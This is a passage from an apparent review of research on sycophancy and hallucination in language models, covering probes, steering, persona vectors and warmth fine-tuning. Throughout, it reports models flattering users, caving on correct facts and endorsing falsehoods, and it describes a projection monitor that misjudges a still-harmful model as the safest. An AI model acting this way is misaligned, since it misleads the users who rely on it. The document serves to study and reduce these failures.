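The praise in this experiment differs from what the tea seller would receive, because the simulated user submits no work for the model to assess. The user introduces themselves as, for example, a maths professor at the California Institute of Technology, then asks about a sum like 18 − 12. No such question could show that a professor is brilliant, so the researchers could safely label every compliment as excessive.

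To measure praise under steering, the researchers forced the model to complete the phrase "Assistant: you are" with an adjective, then used a classifier to label whether the adjective was flattering. The results show that steering can make a model choose "brilliant" over "adequate", but not that it would change how the model weighs a good packaging design against a £2 loss on every box.

The follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguishes praise of a person from praise of their work, and finds that most excessive praise is for the work. Real requests also tend to mix praise with agreement. If the seller writes "I think this plan is solid" and the model replies that it is, the reply both agrees with the seller's opinion and praises the seller's work. The separation between praise like "you are brilliant" and agreement with a claim like "18 − 12 = 5" may not hold for such a reply.

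The experiment also has a category for genuine agreement but none for deserved praise. Its praise direction separates replies with compliments from replies without them, so it can't distinguish deserved praise from undeserved. A developer who suppressed that direction might get a model that never tells anyone their work is good, which would also be a failure of social honesty.

### Facts and opinions in Gemma and Llama

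Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether deferring to the user on facts and deferring on opinions are the same behaviour. They used double dissociation, a test from cognitive science. Suppose a patient with a brain injury can read but can no longer recognise faces. The brain may handle the two tasks separately, or recognising faces may just be harder and so suffer first. If another patient can recognise faces but can't read, difficulty alone can't explain both cases. The equivalent test in a language model is to change each behaviour without changing the other.

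The researchers used two models, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the factual conversations, a user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the opinion conversations, the user stated a strong view, such as that museum curation has become a marketing game, and the assistant took a more neutral position. The user then objected with a stock phrase such as "No, that's not true", and the model wrote the next reply. For each model and kind of conversation, they kept 500 replies that gave in to the objection and 500 that did not. They trained probes and computed steering directions on one kind of conversation, then tested them on both.

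| Model | Tested on | Probe from same kind (AUROC) | Probe from other kind (AUROC) | Steering from same kind | Steering from other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| | Opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

(The steering columns give the largest change in how often the model gave way, in percentage points.)

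In Gemma, the two behaviours nearly coincide. The cosine between their steering directions was +0.84, and a direction computed from opinions worked on facts almost as well as one computed from facts. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and both probes and steering were much less effective when transferred from one behaviour to the other. The behaviours are only partly separate in Llama, though, because steering with the other behaviour's direction still changed the results by 11 and 19 points. Pandey found that opinion and factual correctness have nearly perpendicular directions, which is closer to the Llama result.

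The behaviours may look like one in Gemma partly because of its phrasing. Gemma tends to use set phrases when it gives way, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" on a fact and "You're right to push back" on an opinion. A simple classifier given only the text of the replies, without the activations, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual conversations and 0.91 on its opinion conversations. A probe could therefore transfer well by detecting a stock apology. The text classifier scored lower on Llama (0.88 and 0.84), so Llama's probes must have detected somewhat more than wording.

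Gemma gave way more often on factual questions than on opinion questions, even though one direction could control its behaviour on both. Before the researchers balanced the data, it gave way in 74% of the clear-cut factual cases and 26% of the opinion cases. Llama gave way in 34% of the factual cases and 44% of the opinion cases. A developer could not have predicted Gemma's behaviour on opinions from its behaviour on facts.

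Baez and colleagues also tested whether treating the behaviours separately helps reduce them. On Llama, a single direction computed from both kinds of conversation lowered sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many replies became unclear or contradictory. Two separate directions, each with its own strength, lowered it to 9% and 7%. Using two directions should give some advantage, because the combined direction is roughly their average and a search over two strengths includes that average. But the gain on opinions is large enough to suggest that the single direction leaves something out.

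Whether correcting one behaviour would reduce the other may therefore depend on the model. These two models differ in size, training data and post-training, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters. The pretrained base alone doesn't seem to determine the result. Tülu 3 comes from the same pretrained Llama as the chat model that Baez and colleagues used. When Yang and colleagues computed a direction from opinion questions and added it to Tülu 3, its average sycophancy score on 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs rose from 21.5 to 41.8 out of 100. The same method raised SmolLM3's score from 23.0 to 49.5, but OLMo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0.

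### Removing deference and measuring feedback

Neither steering study included requests for feedback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did, after disabling some of the weights that make models give way on facts. They collected 512 cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if the weight were zero:

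pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a reply a lower probability. Out of billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring others to zero. For comparison, they gave the unaltered models either a gentle instruction to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing, or a blunt one to put truth above approval and point out flaws.

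| Model | Measure | Original | Pruned | Gentle instruction | Blunt instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gives way on facts | 57.4 | 37.5 | 21.8 | 43.2 |
| | Positive feedback on work | 49.4 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| | Advice (ELEPHANT) | 93.7 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gives way on facts | 51.3 | 29.4 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| | Positive feedback on work | 42.2 | 47.9 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
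| | Advice (ELEPHANT) | 96.3 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 95.0 |

(All figures are percentages. Higher means more deferential, more positive or more sycophantic.)

Pruning made both models defer much less on facts, but it did not make their feedback on mathematical work, arguments and poems less positive overall. This is the most direct evidence so far that reducing deference on facts can leave overpraise unchanged. In Qwen, the gentle instruction had nearly the opposite effect, reducing positive feedback by 13 points but deference on facts by only three. Together these results resemble a double dissociation between deference and praise. But the evidence is weak. The feedback percentages appear to come from only 74 pieces of mathematical work, 22 arguments and 28 poems, so a change of a few points could easily be chance. Less positive feedback is also not always more honest, since some of the work may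 have deserved praise.

Shapira and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that models' giving way on facts may have little to do with pleasing anyone. In their tests on four frontier models, a false claim from an apparently reliable expert or lookup tool changed more answers than the same claim from the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer had almost no effect. On this account, a model that accepts the £400 million figure is giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence. Inflating a review of the tea plan would be a different fault, because asking "is my plan good?" gives the model no evidence that it is.

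In the test of who would see the answer, the models also learned that their score depended only on factual correctness, which could have suppressed any tendency to please. But pruning provides some independent support, since it also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights behind deference overlapped by 30% to 39% with those behind accepting such corrections, but by only about 1% with those behind plain factual recall. A pruned model might stick to £40 million even when the seller pastes in a sound new survey.

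### From separate directions to separate training effects

Steering changes one behaviour at a time because the researcher chooses the direction, but training can change several at once. Suppose agreement and praise vary along two axes of the model's activations, at right angles to each other. Steering could move the model by (−2, 0), which reduces agreement and leaves praise unchanged. Training might move it by (−2, −1.5), which reduces both, or by (−2, +1), which makes it firmer about facts but more flattering. The right angle allows all of these outcomes, and the one training produces depends on what it rewards.

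A broad instruction can change these behaviours together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a prompt designed to make a chatbot more sycophantic raised both agreement and flattery in every task. This is unsurprising, because a model told to please the user can do so in everything it writes.

After ordinary training, the model families that Yang and colleagues tested gave in less on facts than their pretrained versions did, but agreed more with users' opinions and gave more sycophantic advice. The parts of the advice score also changed separately. Fine-tuning on example replies sharply increased how much the models validated users and avoided giving direct guidance, whereas the pretrained models already accepted users' doubtful premises. Pretrained models often answer incoherently, which makes the starting scores less reliable, but the pattern is the same in all three families.

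More targeted training also has uneven effects. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, fine-tuned about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma 2 models on prompts that contained a false belief, paired with replies that did not adopt it. In the 9-billion-parameter model, agreement with users' philosophical opinions fell from 99% to 61%, but agreement with their political opinions rose from 74% to 86%. The model's favouritism towards ideas credited to the user fell from 0.98 to 0.54 points. Of these measures, this is the closest to a feedback request. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this favouritism rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.66. The training may therefore have made the larger model fairer to users' ideas, but not the smaller one.

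It may also not be possible to tell from the training data which behaviours will change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%, although they found no open examples of that behaviour in the data. In about half of the training pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred reply and a small one the rejected reply, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained on those pairs with the preferences reversed, OLMo 3's rate fell to 0.6%.

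The student model apparently learned from general differences between its two teachers, including one that no single example showed. If the preferred teacher also praised people more lavishly, the student could pick up both habits, even if the directions for those habits were perpendicular. Blank and colleagues tested only multiple-choice facts, so they could not tell whether OLMo 3 had also become more flattering.

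## What persona vectors show about hallucination and sycophancy

Blank and colleagues' model picked up a habit that no single training example displayed. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can help developers notice such changes early and, if possible, prevent them. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers compute it by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that do not. They have computed one for hallucination and one for sycophancy, so they can test whether training that moves a model along the hallucination vector also moves it along the sycophancy vector.

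### How to compute a persona vector

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. It uses five instructions to show the trait, five instructions not to show it, and 20 questions likely to bring it out, which together produce 200 answers. For hallucination, one instruction is to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty".

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, add a filter. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and they keep a pair of answers to the same question only if the trait answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. They then average the activations over each reply and subtract:

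persona vector = average over trait answers − average over contrasting answers

This is the same difference of averages that gives any simple direction, except that the examples are whole replies the model wrote itself.

The vector captures whatever the instructions change, so it depends on their wording. Grant and colleagues' sycophancy instructions are to praise the user as well as agree. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for those two behaviours, so a single sycophancy vector mixes them. In one instruction, the model is also told to please the user even if that makes its answer less factually accurate. Some of the overlap between a sycophancy vector and a hallucination vector may therefore come from the instructions, and be weak evidence about how the model handles honesty.

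### Monitoring, steering and preventative steering

To monitor a model, researchers project its activations onto the persona vector, which measures how far the activations extend in that direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. It explains that a vector of activations can describe a change in weights because fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector to the activations. If that constant vector is a multiple of the persona vector, fine-tuning amounts to permanent steering.

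*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors, including the one for sycophancy, form early in pretraining and that researchers can still use them to steer the finished model.

Steering can also help researchers estimate how often rare failures occur. Suppose a model flatters the tea seller in one reply out of 1,000. Measuring that rate directly would take many thousands of replies. Now suppose steering makes half of the replies flattering, and each flattering reply is 500 times as likely with steering as without it. Researchers can divide the steered rate by 500 to get the original rate of one in 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this approach to estimate rates of sycophancy and hallucination with 5% of the samples needed for direct measurement.

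Preventative steering is less intuitive. Developers add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards:

activation during training = activation from the weights + strength × persona vector

Suppose the training data would raise the model's activation along the trait direction from 0 to 3. If the added vector supplies 2, the weights have to supply only 1, which is what remains when the developers remove the vector. If the vector supplies 4, training makes the weights supply −1 to compensate. Grant and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind when their training data pushed the model's activations towards the trait without an added vector, but away from it with a strong enough one.

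### How training one trait can register on another

Imagine a model with only two dimensions of activation. Its hallucination vector is (1, 0) and its sycophancy vector is (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. A developer trains the model on invented facts, and its activations shift by (2, 0). The projections are

onto hallucination: 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2

onto sycophancy: 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

The sycophancy reading rises by 1.2 even though the developer trained only hallucination, because the two vectors overlap. Training against hallucination might also reduce sycophancy, since a shift of (−2, 0) would lower the sycophancy reading by 1.2. But real training doesn't necessarily follow the hallucination vector exactly. A shift of (−2, 1.5) reduces hallucination just as much and leaves the sycophancy reading unchanged, since −2 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.

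Vectors for different traits can overlap, sometimes heavily. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless", which it attributes to stereotypes in the model's training text.

### Why a projection is not yet a change in behaviour

Even in the toy example, the projection could rise by 1.2, from 1 to 2.2, without the model flattering anyone. The model might start to flatter only when its projection passes 3, or flattery might depend only on the second dimension, which the training never moved.

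The shared dimension might also have little to do with honesty. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona vectors into smaller features. One of the ten features closest to the vector for an "evil" persona represented elaborate, dramatic prose, and the same feature appeared in the list for hallucination. A model that picked up a dramatic style could score higher on both vectors without making anything up or showing malice.

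Trait labels can also be misleading. In preliminary tests on small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that a sycophancy vector aligned most closely with extraversion, but also noticeably with "honesty-humility", one of six traits in a standard personality scale. The paper suggests the second alignment is probably due to modesty, which is part of that trait, so it doesn't necessarily mean that making a model more honest makes it more sycophantic.

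For these reasons, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) separately measured the projection, another model's rating of the reply, and the model's decision, such as how much money to share. Grant and colleagues' results show how far such measures can diverge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant gave malicious advice. They protected one copy with preventative steering and another with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training conversations telling the model to show the trait, then removes that instruction after training.

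| Model | "Evil" score (0–100) | Change in projection onto the evil vector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | – |
| Trained without protection | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Trained with inoculation prompts | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained with preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The two protected models behaved about equally badly, but their projections moved in opposite directions. The model trained with preventative steering had a lower projection than the original, harmless model, yet it scored 33 points higher for evil. Someone who monitored only the projection would have judged it the safest of the four. (The researchers took the projections while the models read the training conversations, and the scores from replies to new questions, which may explain part of the mismatch.)

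Readings taken from training data can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) took a dishonesty reading from the data before training. Within each subject, the reading rose with the share of wrong answers, but across all subjects together it had almost no relation to how badly the trained models behaved.

### Protection with the wrong vector

Grant and colleagues also tested whether adding a vector for one trait during training protects a model against data that teaches another. With malicious data, the matching evil vector cut the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3. A sycophancy vector of the same length left 95% of the original score, close to the 98% left by a random vector. If sycophancy and malice were expressions of one bad character, the sycophancy vector should have protected the model much more.

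In a second comparison, they used the vectors at their natural lengths, which were similar, and trained separate models on malicious and sycophantic conversations.

| Vector added during training | Evil score after malicious data | Sycophancy score after sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Evil, strength 1.5 | 44.5 | 80.6 |
| Evil, strength 5 | – | 59.2 |
| Sycophancy, strength 1.5 | 87.1 | 56.2 |
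| Sycophancy, strength 5 | 81.4 | – |

Each vector worked best against its own trait, but the evil vector also protected substantially against sycophancy, while the sycophancy vector protected little against evil. The angle between the vectors can't explain this asymmetry, since it is the same whichever vector comes first. Grant and colleagues predicted the asymmetry before training by measuring which way the data would push the model's activations. The data pushed the model away from both traits when the evil vector was in place, but only away from sycophancy when the sycophancy vector was.

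The evil vector may protect the model partly because a strong vector can interfere with learning in general. In another test, the researchers rewrote the malicious replies in capital letters to see whether protection would also block a harmless habit. Almost all of the trained model's text was in capitals without protection, but only 11.5% was with the evil vector at strength 3. Strength 5 may therefore have made it harder for the model to learn anything from the sycophantic data. But the sycophancy vector at strength 5 left an evil score of 81.4, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference.

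Inoculation prompts gave more erratic results. When Grant and colleagues tried to protect against the malicious data with instructions to be sycophantic, the evil score ranged from 12 to 84 depending on the instruction. On average, these prompts left 66% of the unprotected score, compared with 95% for neutral instructions and 97% for irrelevant facts. This difference may not reflect a connection between sycophancy and evil, because one of the more protective sycophancy prompts also reduced the use of capital letters, which has nothing to do with sycophancy. With the capital-letter data, that prompt left 55% of the evil score and 53% of the capitals, so it seems to have blocked learning of whatever the data contained.

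*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a broader study of how training one trait affects others, also found asymmetry. The effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of 0.56 with the effect of training B on A under reinforcement learning, but only 0.18 under fine-tuning on example replies. The best predictor of a model's side effects was what happened to other models after the same training. The paper concludes that Marks and colleagues' account, in which training moves a model among characters, is broadly right but leaves much unexplained. Because of the asymmetry, an experiment on how sycophancy training affects hallucination could not replace one on how hallucination training affects sycophancy.

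### Why hallucination is a harder case

Grant and colleagues ran the cross-trait comparison only for evil and sycophancy, so they did not test whether a hallucination vector protects against sycophancy. The hallucination vector barely protected the model even against hallucination. After training on invented answers, the Qwen2.5 model scored 99.3 for hallucination without protection and 86.0 with the hallucination vector at strength 9. By comparison, a sycophancy vector at strength 2 cut the sycophancy score from 94.2 to 37.1, and a vector for talking like a pirate cut the pirate-speech score from 87.9 to zero.

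One reason may be that a model can learn to hallucinate without moving along its hallucination vector. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the invented answers pushed activations slightly away from that vector at the start of training, yet the trained model had a hallucination score of 99.2. Similarly, when the researchers deleted the part of the training signal along the evil vector, the model still reached an evil score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 with the signal intact. Reversing that part of the signal lowered the score to 0.5, so the direction does affect the trait, but training can evidently produce the trait in other ways.

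This makes the toy example a less reliable guide to real training. The example assumes that training on invented facts moves the model along (1, 0). If the real shift is in a different direction, the overlap between the hallucination and sycophancy vectors is of little help in predicting how sycophancy will change.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, came closer to testing hallucination and sycophancy together. They steered three small models away from hallucination and measured the side effects, including uncritical agreement with users. They derived the steering directions from contrasting examples, much as is done for persona vectors. Their hallucination tests included questions that lacked the necessary information, so the right response was to abstain. Where steering reduced hallucination, it generally changed other behaviours very little, although the models'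 political views shifted unpredictably. This is consistent with hallucination and sycophancy being mostly separate, but the reductions in hallucination were modest, and a weak intervention tends to have weak side effects even when two traits are connected.

Izawa and colleagues' results include a comparison in the other direction. Steering towards or away from sycophancy changed their two models' scores on the MMLU exam questions by no more than 0.5%. Of the six traits they tested, only hallucination affected those scores more. A model can therefore become much more deferential in conversation and still know just as many facts. (Panickssery's direction for agreement did affect factual answers, but in a pretrained model and on questions designed to elicit popular errors.)

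Izawa and colleagues also found that, in each model, the same three attention heads contributed most to the vectors for sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness. These heads seem to control the style of a reply in general, so their contribution to both the hallucination and sycophancy vectors is no evidence of a common honesty trait. Without the results for the other three traits, this overlap would look like Pandey's evidence for shared machinery.

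### Borrowing a sceptic's or a judge's vector

If honesty belongs to a character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, moving a model towards a frank character should make it less sycophantic, even if the method for moving it isn't built from examples of sycophancy. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this with vectors that other researchers had made for general roles. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays a role, such as a judge, and when it responds in its default character. Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy data only to choose how strongly to apply each vector.

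They tested Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) on 300 philosophical questions. In each one, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it. The main measure was

sycophancy = log(probability of the user's answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

On average, the vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate reduced this measure 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen.

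The results differ when measured by the answers the models chose. The purpose-built vector made Gemma side with the user 8.9 percentage points less often, and the three role vectors averaged a 9.2-point reduction. In Qwen, the purpose-built vector produced a 20.9-point reduction, while the role vectors averaged only 13.0 because the judge vector's reduction was just 4.4. The judge vector made Qwen less confident in the user's answer, but usually not enough to change its choice. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's score on the main measure, by more than a third as much as the purpose-built vector, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing the model.

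The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the cosines for the three critical roles were zero or slightly positive. Based on projection alone, these roles should have left sycophancy unchanged or raised it slightly, but all three reduced it. In the toy example, by contrast, the sycophancy reading rose and behaviour might not have changed. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour, since later layers of the model may combine their effects. The angle between a hallucination vector and a sycophancy vector would therefore not be enough to tell whether the traits are coupled.

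A role's name does not reliably predict how its vector will affect sycophancy. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards those roles and Qwen away from them. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably make either model more sycophantic.

To check whether the critical roles simply made Qwen contradict everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. The devil's advocate vector left three cases unresolved. The sceptic and judge results suggest that a model can become less deferential about opinions without becoming less accurate about facts. But the test was small, and a model that got 17% of such facts wrong would still have about a one-in-20 chance of a perfect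 score. Since Qwen already had a perfect score without steering, the test also could not have detected an improvement in factual honesty.

Most of the evidence from persona vectors comes from tests like these, in which a model chooses between two answers or another model rates its replies to about 20 set questions. Kelkar and colleagues did not measure praise, but one of their examples suggests how a review might differ from a multiple-choice answer. When a user argued in the voice of John Locke that all knowledge comes from experience, unsteered Gemma called it an honour to talk with such an influential mind. With the sceptic vector, Gemma wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but it chose the same multiple-choice answer both times. Similarly, a model could give a tea seller a sterner review without changing its verdict on the plan.

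## How training for warmth affects factual accuracy

Kelkar and colleagues made a model sterner by steering it while it ran, but developers usually set a model's manner through training, and many want it to be friendly. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer and then tested them on factual questions. If the training had changed only the models' manner, their accuracy should have stayed the same.

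### Five models trained to sound like a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, sampling equally from six kinds of conversation, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend while preserving the exact meaning and every fact. If ChatGPT told a tea seller that each box loses £2, the rewrite should keep that figure and add some reassurance. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

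They fine-tuned five models on these replies: Llama 3.1 in its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, Mistral Small, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o. Human raters found the new models warmer. The original and warm models all answered, in their own words, 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers.

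On plain questions, warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), quotes some of the wrong answers, including one from the warm Mistral model to a question about whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. The model suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and cited declassified documents in support of the escape.

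The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user said. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, for example by saying nothing seemed to be going right. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The earlier version of the paper gives results for each model.

| Model | Plain question | User states a wrong belief | User is sad | User is sad and states a wrong belief |
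|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

(The figures show how many percentage points more errors the warm model made than the original, averaged over the four tests.)

In the paper's summary, the increase is 10 to 30 points, but half of these averages are below 10. Sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in Mistral and GPT-4o, so its effect is less consistent across models than the average suggests.

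The 11-point figure for wrong beliefs also needs care, because it includes errors that a warm model would have made even if the user had expressed no view. Across all the prompts, including the emotional ones, the gap was 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one:

extra deference = 11.0 − 7.6 = 3.4 points

Training for warmth made models more deferential, but about 70% of the gap was a loss of accuracy unrelated to the user's opinion.

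### Checks on other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait being taught, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth had made the models less accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's maths problems, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. The other four seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. For instance, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

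The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards. Refusals of factual questions are harder to interpret because the researchers excluded them from the scores on every test except disinformation. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined 50. If the original mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, excluding them raised its accuracy score, and part of the gap in medicine would come from the warm model answering questions the original had declined. That would still be a loss of factual honesty, but a different one from replacing right answers with wrong ones. The counts are rough because the researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", which a sympathetic reply might also contain.

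Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but controlling for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most important check was to train models to be cold instead of warm. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, then fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and the prompt, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. On plain questions, cold training raised the larger Llama's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.4% and left Qwen's almost unchanged. They conclude that warmth, not fine-tuning in general, caused the warm models' extra errors.

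The researchers also tried asking for warmth without any training, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.5%, but the larger Llama's rose from 78.1% to 82.5%.

### A link in one direction

These results suggest that a model's social manner and its factual accuracy are linked. The rewritten replies were meant to contain the same facts, yet models trained on them got more facts wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being warm, so a model that learns to sound warm may learn to do the same. Preference training could strengthen the association if raters reward warmth over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues also compare the result with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model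 on bad data in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others.

However, these experiments trained models to adopt a different manner and then measured their factual accuracy. They did not test whether training a model to be more careful about facts makes it franker with users. The broader study of how training one trait affects others found that training one trait often affects a second more than training the second affects the first.

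Warmth is also different from flattery. GPT-4o's rewriting instructions included reassuring users and validating their feelings, but not giving higher praise. None of the four tests required a model to judge the user's work. The closest evidence, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as early, is an additional analysis in which warm models affirmed users more in personal-advice scenarios where they shouldn't have.

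### The same kind of data without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the fine-tuning data caused most of the decline in accuracy. The data came from ShareGPT, which is largely long conversations, while the tests consist of single questions. Training on long conversations may make a model worse at answering single questions, whatever the tone.

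To test this, they built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on three versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another made every reply warm. The third matched the tone to the topic: direct for facts and code, firm when correcting the user, professional for medical and legal matters, and warm for emotional support. The average changes on the three factual tests that both groups used were as follows.

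| Model | Original replies | All replies warm | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

(Changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.)

Training on the original replies harmed accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. The warm replies did slightly more harm to Llama and Qwen3, but the difference was less than two points, which is too small to be confident about with tests of 500 to 790 questions.

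Training on ChatGPT's original replies made Shi and colleagues' models less warm as well as less accurate. It lowered their empathy scores on a set of counselling questions, from 3.95 to 3.04 out of 5 in Qwen3's case. Training on ordinary replies can also make a model warmer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3 validated 18.9% of advice-seekers just before fine-tuning on example replies and 80.9% just after.

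Shi and colleagues then trained on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, some of them taken from the tests' own training questions. Average accuracy on the same three factual tests fell by only 0.6 points when every reply was warm, and by 1.9 points when the tone was matched to the topic. So the choice of data protected accuracy on plain questions, while matching the tone improved belief honesty and resistance to sycophancy.

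This is weaker evidence that warmth is harmless than it may appear. Training on the warm version of the smaller dataset raised Llama's counselling score by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 for warm ShareGPT replies. With so small an increase in warmth, the result is limited evidence about whether warmth reduces accuracy. The smaller dataset also had no version with an unaltered tone.

Other results in the same paper suggest that warmth can do harm without any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues gave two models the friendly system prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA. A shift in training data can't explain this, because there was no training. (The TriviaQA drop may be partly an artefact, since that test required an exact match and a chatty paraphrase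 could lose the point.)

However, a prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second avoided the loss. It raised Llama's scores to 79.9% on TruthfulQA and 58.6% on MedQA, and still made the model slightly more empathetic than the plain prompt did.

### Why the two controls disagree

Both groups trained models on ShareGPT conversations without making them warmer. Accuracy held steady or improved in Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models but fell by several points in Shi and colleagues' models.

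One possible reason is that a cold style is not a neutral one. Suppose that training on these conversations costs 6 points in any style, that a direct style gains 6, and that a warm style costs 1. The three kinds of training would then produce these changes:

original replies: −6

warm replies: −6 − 1 = −7

cold replies: −6 + 6 = 0

These invented numbers roughly reproduce both sets of results. Under this explanation, the cold control masked the damage caused by fine-tuning, and most of the gap between warm and cold models came from the benefits of directness. A comparison of only warm and cold replies can't rule this explanation out.

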